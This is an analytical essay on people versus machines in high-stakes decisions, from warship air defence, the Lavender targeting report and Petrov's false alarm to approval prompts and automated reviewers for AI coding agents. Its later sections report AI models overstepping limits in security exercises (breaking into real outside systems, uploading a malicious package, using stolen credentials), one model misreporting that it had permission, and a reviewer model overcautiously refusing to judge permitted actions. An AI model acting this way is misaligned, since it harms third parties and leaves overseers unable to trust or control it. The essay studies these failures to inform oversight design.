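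How sure should the captain have been before he fired? Suppose the aircraft was either a fighter about to attack, with probability *p*, or an airliner with 290 people on board. If an attack would kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and every life counts equally, he should fire only when

37 × *p* > 290 × (1 − *p*)

This requires him to be about 89% sure. If an attack would kill 400 people on the ship, the threshold drops to 42%. If he counts only the lives of his own crew, he should fire at anything that might be an attacker. A program that made the decision would need a rule for whose lives to count, however accurately it recognised aircraft.

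### Why two disasters can't give error rates

| | Patriot and the Tornado | *Vincennes* and Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine indicated | An incoming missile (wrong) | A climbing aircraft (right) |
| What the crew believed | A missile was attacking them | A fighter was descending towards them |
| Who decided to fire | The crew | The captain |
| What might have prevented it | A short delay, narrower criteria, a working transponder | A clearer display, a check of the reported height |

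The Patriot and *Vincennes* mistakes both came from a combination of people and equipment, so neither case tests people or machines alone. Those who distrust machines can still point out that Patriot misclassified a friendly jet, and those who distrust people can point out that the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data.

They also can't show how often each kind of mistake happens. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many aircraft each system tracked, how often people or machines correctly held fire, and how many real attacks they missed. But inquiries examine disasters rather than the thousands of uneventful tracks, and near misses often leave no public record.

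Even with a full count of aircraft, a single event is too little to estimate an error rate precisely. If a system makes one fatal mistake in a year, its long-run average could plausibly be as low as 0.03 a year or as high as 5.6. Two systems with one disaster each could therefore have very different error rates. The disasters are better evidence about causes. They suggest that a crew under attack needs an independent way to check what the computer or a colleague has just reported.

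### Lavender and the targets in Gaza

An air-defence crew has only minutes to decide because the aircraft is already on its way. Planners who choose whom to bomb usually have longer, so they can't justify a hurried check by a lack of time. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, in partnership with the Hebrew site Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

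According to these officers, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

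That check could catch very few mistakes. If Lavender confused a man with a militant who had the same name, or flagged a police officer because his phone calls resembled a militant's, confirming his sex would not reveal the error. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Lavender's output was formally advisory, but a person who checks so little adds almost nothing to the machine's decision.

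The 10% error rate is also uncertain. People can belong to an organisation without fighting for it, and the officers said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. A lower threshold would normally add more people to the list wrongly. If 10% of the 37,000 were mistakes, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, but this isn't a death toll because the army didn't attack everyone on the list.

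The officers said the army reserved the more careful checks for senior commanders because it didn't want to spend much time or expensive munitions on ordinary fighters. In the early weeks, it allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 when the target was a senior commander.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules. Outsiders haven't been able to inspect the program or the records of individual strikes, so the report's figures remain allegations from insiders.

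If the officers' account is right, the army gave more scrutiny to targets of greater military importance. Military importance measures what the army gains from a correct strike, but not the harm done by a wrong one. If the army mistakes a man for a junior fighter, he loses his life just as he would if it mistook him for a commander, and his family and neighbours may die with him.

The bank's test for whether a review is worth doing shows how much this matters. Suppose an hour of proper checking per target would cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, and each wrong strike kills five people. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 1,000 hours and save 250 lives, or one life for every four hours of work. But an army that counted only its munitions and analysts' time would conclude that the check wasn't worth doing when the bomb was cheap and the target was junior.

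A defender of quick checks could reply that militants may kill soldiers or civilians while analysts deliberate, and that people choosing targets without Lavender make mistakes too. Both points are relevant, but nobody has published an error rate for the older method, and the delay would have to lead to a great many deaths to outweigh the lives saved in this example. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the same concern came up at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

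### What the Red Cross and its opponents want

As the officers described it, Lavender would fall outside many proposed rules on autonomous weapons, because it marks people but a person approves the strike and a pilot drops the bomb. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it would allow a similar program to compile lists without a senior review. *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would bring such programs under the rules.

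The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants a treaty with three main parts:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- limits on all others, covering the types of target, the area and duration of use, the presence of civilians, and the ability of a person to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time

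The committee argues that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. That makes it hard to apply legal rules that depend on the circumstances, such as the ban on attacking someone who is surrendering. The committee also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software decide who dies, and better accuracy wouldn't remove that objection.

The proposal considers the target and the setting as well as the stakes. It could allow a gun that shoots down missiles over a warship, where the stakes are very high but the target is an object and the setting is limited. It would ban a sentry robot that shoots at people, however accurate it was. Roughly 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the US opposes one. The UN had hoped for a treaty by 2026,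 but as of July governments still disagreed even about how to define these weapons.

Supporters of autonomy argue that it could save civilians. A 2018 American government paper contends that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to bystanders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a soldier who fears a stranger may be about to shoot has a reason to shoot first, while a robot can risk waiting because only a machine is lost if it is wrong.

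Arkin's argument is plausible, but it favours robots programmed to wait when the situation is uncertain. An army could program the same machine to protect itself, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels allows weapons designed to do so. The claim about accuracy also needs evidence from realistic conditions, in which the enemy uses decoys and jamming and civilians behave unpredictably.

Another argument for autonomy is that remote control depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without such a link. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater danger to the US than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its makers intend. He may be right about some defensive weapons, as the *Stark* shows. But the risk of falling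 behind an enemy doesn't show that a weapon will hit fewer of the wrong people, and an unreliable weapon can kill the troops who use it.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the US had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

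Petrov later explained that a real American attack would probably have begun with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed any launch. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

The case is good evidence that a person can notice something a warning system leaves out, but not that only a person could. A program that required radar confirmation of the satellites' warning would also have held back. The danger came from relying on one kind of sensor, as it later did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

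American warning systems failed in similar ways. In November 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet attack because of data from a training exercise, and in June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the warnings against data directly from the sensors and found no attack.

People have a good record of catching false nuclear alarms, but we don't know how often they would miss a real attack, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. An officer who dismissed every warning so far would have been right every time.

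A few strategists have argued for giving machines a larger role. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the US consider an automated response system, because faster missiles could leave a president too little time to decide. Missiles launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the US, and a submarine close to the coast could strike much sooner. An enemy that believed it could destroy the government before anyone gave an order might be more tempted to attack.

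But a president doesn't have to answer within minutes as long as some weapons would survive the attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find and could retaliate hours or days later. A country that waits may lose some of its land-based missiles, while a mistaken launch could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. The *Vincennes* had no comparable way to survive an attack and respond later.

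Even a very reliable program could be too dangerous to control nuclear launches. Suppose the sensors produce one serious false alarm every ten years, and the program mistakes 1% of these for a real attack. The risk of an accidental launch would be 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. In most fields, engineers could repair the program after its first failure, but after a nuclear war they might not get the chance.

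The Soviet Union tried to avoid both dangers with a system called Perimeter, which went into service in the mid-1980s. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a bunker would decide whether to launch. Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version but left the final decision to people. Because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders' survival, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

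### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

The US also promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Its defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision.

In June 2026, the White House may have revoked a written rule that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from these nuclear decisions. The memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 also revoked the October 2024 memorandum it replaced, along with "associated guidance", which presumably included the framework containing that rule. The revocation doesn't authorise automatic launch, and the White House may have put a similar rule in the new memorandum's classified annex.

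The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would be firmer than a policy statement, because a later administration couldn't drop it without Congress. The prohibition wasn't law in late October 2026, when the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to strengthen the bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, and it doesn't appear to have become law since. The House and Senate must agree on one text before the bill can go to the president.

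The ban would also leave out much of what could go wrong. The Arms Control Association notes that it doesn't cover nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would address. As the association quotes it, the ban also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings that inform it. In 1983 the Soviet computer could not launch anything, and the danger was that people would believe its warning. The 2022 promise was broader in this respect because it also covered actions critical to "informing" the president.

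China has made similar promises. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

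Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the word "involved" could describe either Petrov, who questioned a warning, or an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name. Neither government has published a way to check that the other keeps its promise. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how much time an officer has to question a computer's warning.

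## Which actions of an AI agent need a person's approval?

Anthropic describes an AI agent as planning a step, taking it, observing the result and repeating until it finishes the task or needs to check with a person. Someone who works with an agent may have to approve or refuse dozens of actions a day, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money, while an officer may have to question a false missile warning once in a career.

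The usual rule is that an agent's authority shrinks as the stakes rise. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this rule in three steps: software blocks any action on a forbidden list, allows low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

If only irreversible actions needed approval, agents would seldom have to ask. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. Claude rated 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would ask about four times.

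A reversible action can still be serious, and reading someone's private messages can't be undone even though it changes nothing on the computer. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about what access they would give an agent. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, but 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data.

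In practice, agents ask for approval far more often than four times in 500. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval because they reached outside the agent's sandbox, a restricted workspace. An automatic reviewer refused seven of them. If all its decisions were correct, a person who approved all 720 without reading them would have been right 99% of the time. Doctors learn to dismiss warnings in similar conditions, when almost all the warnings can be safely ignored.

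### What people do when an agent asks

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show carelessness. A trial that Anthropic commissioned tested users' care more directly, by replacing one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

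The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. That less easily explains why their attention fell during the session, when they went from catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People describe their own reviewing more favorably. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But a third admitted becoming less careful over time.

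Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work. But people interrupted most often to supply missing information or corrections, and an interruption can't restore a file the agent has permanently deleted.

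*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Do fewer questions make people more careful?

Defenders of the usual rule can reply that these people were tired of trivial questions, and that an agent should ask only about actions that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came close to testing this. It had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

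| What the agent asked about | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Actions that a model selected | 10 | 53.9% |
| Actions covered by the user's own "ask" rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model's selection included all seven unrequested actions, so people should have refused seven in ten requests, compared with seven in 18 when the agent asked about everything. If fewer, more relevant questions had made people more attentive, we would expect them to have refused more. They refused slightly less, though the difference could be chance. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so we can't tell from it what happens after weeks of trivial requests. Some of the seven actions were also fairly harmless, such as the lounge pass, which a traveller might want.

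The third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and when the agent later asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them.

Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may be rejecting plans that are clumsy rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. Reviewing the whole task can also reveal harm that is hard to see in single requests. For example, an agent might move family photographs into a temporary folder and later empty that folder, and each step would look routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that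 shows the combined effect of an agent's actions. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions than people who read an ordinary log, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

### A second model that can block the first

The reverse arrangement takes most of these decisions away from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version:

1. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no review.
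2. For other actions, a second model compares what the agent proposes with what the user requested. A quick check, which leans towards blocking, clears most of them.
3. The second model reasons about the rest more carefully and blocks those it still classes as dangerous.
4. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

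The more dangerous an action looks, the more the automated reviewer's decision matters, so in this respect machine authority grows with the stakes. OpenAI's version works similarly at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI explains that it changes who reviews a request, but not which actions need approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made its reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans.

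Both companies have published error rates.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from employees' work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, commands planted in the trial | 11% of 1,053 | not published |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented dangers and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate in the first row could be from about 9% to 30%. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the rates in that row would mean about eight correct blocks and 40 wrongful ones. Those wrongful blocks are less worrying than they would be in a hospital, because a wrongly blocked agent usually just tries another way.

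The trial also shows that a distracted person adds little. The reviewer let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Blocking a command whenever either the reviewer or the tester objected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

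Despite these results, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice may be consistent with the results, because the 13.6% figure describes people who met one dangerous command in a series of harmless ones. Someone who sets aside an hour to check one change to a payment system may do far better, but neither company has published a figure for that kind of review.

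### When nobody has said what is allowed

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "Clean up the branches", for instance, hasn't said whether the agent may delete copies that colleagues share.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness from outside the companies. They gave three coding agents tasks with gaps in the instructions, such as deleting old experiment files without saying whose. The products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. These rates are much worse than the companies' own, largely because the tasks were ambiguous. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule the agent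 broke was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known it.

The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. One such rule was that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
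| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. When the agents received it at the start of the task, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. This result is close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote the rules from the answer key, and a real user may not think of the right restriction. Still, spending a minute on the instructions may prevent more harm than approving every step afterwards.

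### Can an agent tell when its actions are grave?

An agent that decides when to ask for approval has to recognise a serious action before taking it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had failed to do so. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, where they broke into outside systems.

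In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell a real system from a fake one, but not while trying to finish a task.

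When the researchers replayed a key moment with stronger evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task worked better, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

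Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and it acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it usually said yes, but when they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. More evidence that the company was real didn't change its behaviour, but a note prohibiting access stopped it completely. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, nobody had told the agent which systems it could access.

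In these exercises the models were told to attack something, so the results are a poor guide to how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. In everyday coding, agents show some ability to tell when to stop. Anthropic's usage study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But a complex task isn't necessarily a dangerous one, and how often the agent asked doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments.

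A separate reviewer has the advantage of not having spent hours pursuing the goal. Anthropic ran its coding tool's reviewer on the records of three of the incidents. The reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent the harm, but only 7% in the third incident, which looked much like a normal exercise. Another monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. This supports the decision to show the coding tool's reviewer the agent's actions but not its justifications.

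In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had concluded that the setting was fake. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

### Refusals that no user can lift

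Approval requests and automatic reviewers mainly protect the user, who can consent to a risk to their own files but not on behalf of a company whose database the agent is about to enter. This is the best argument for refusals that the user can't override, whether they come from the model or from a filter around it.

Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks work this way, and a single flag is enough to end a session. They would have stopped all three incidents that the company tested, at the instructions. But they also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each session, including many from before the model reached the real internet. Anthropic leaves the filters off in such tests because they would have stopped the authorised exercise as well as the attack.

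Yang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The new model let through one of 24 excessive actions, down from ten. This drop isn't evidence of better judgement, because the model refused to judge any of the 197 cases that reached its second, slower check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.
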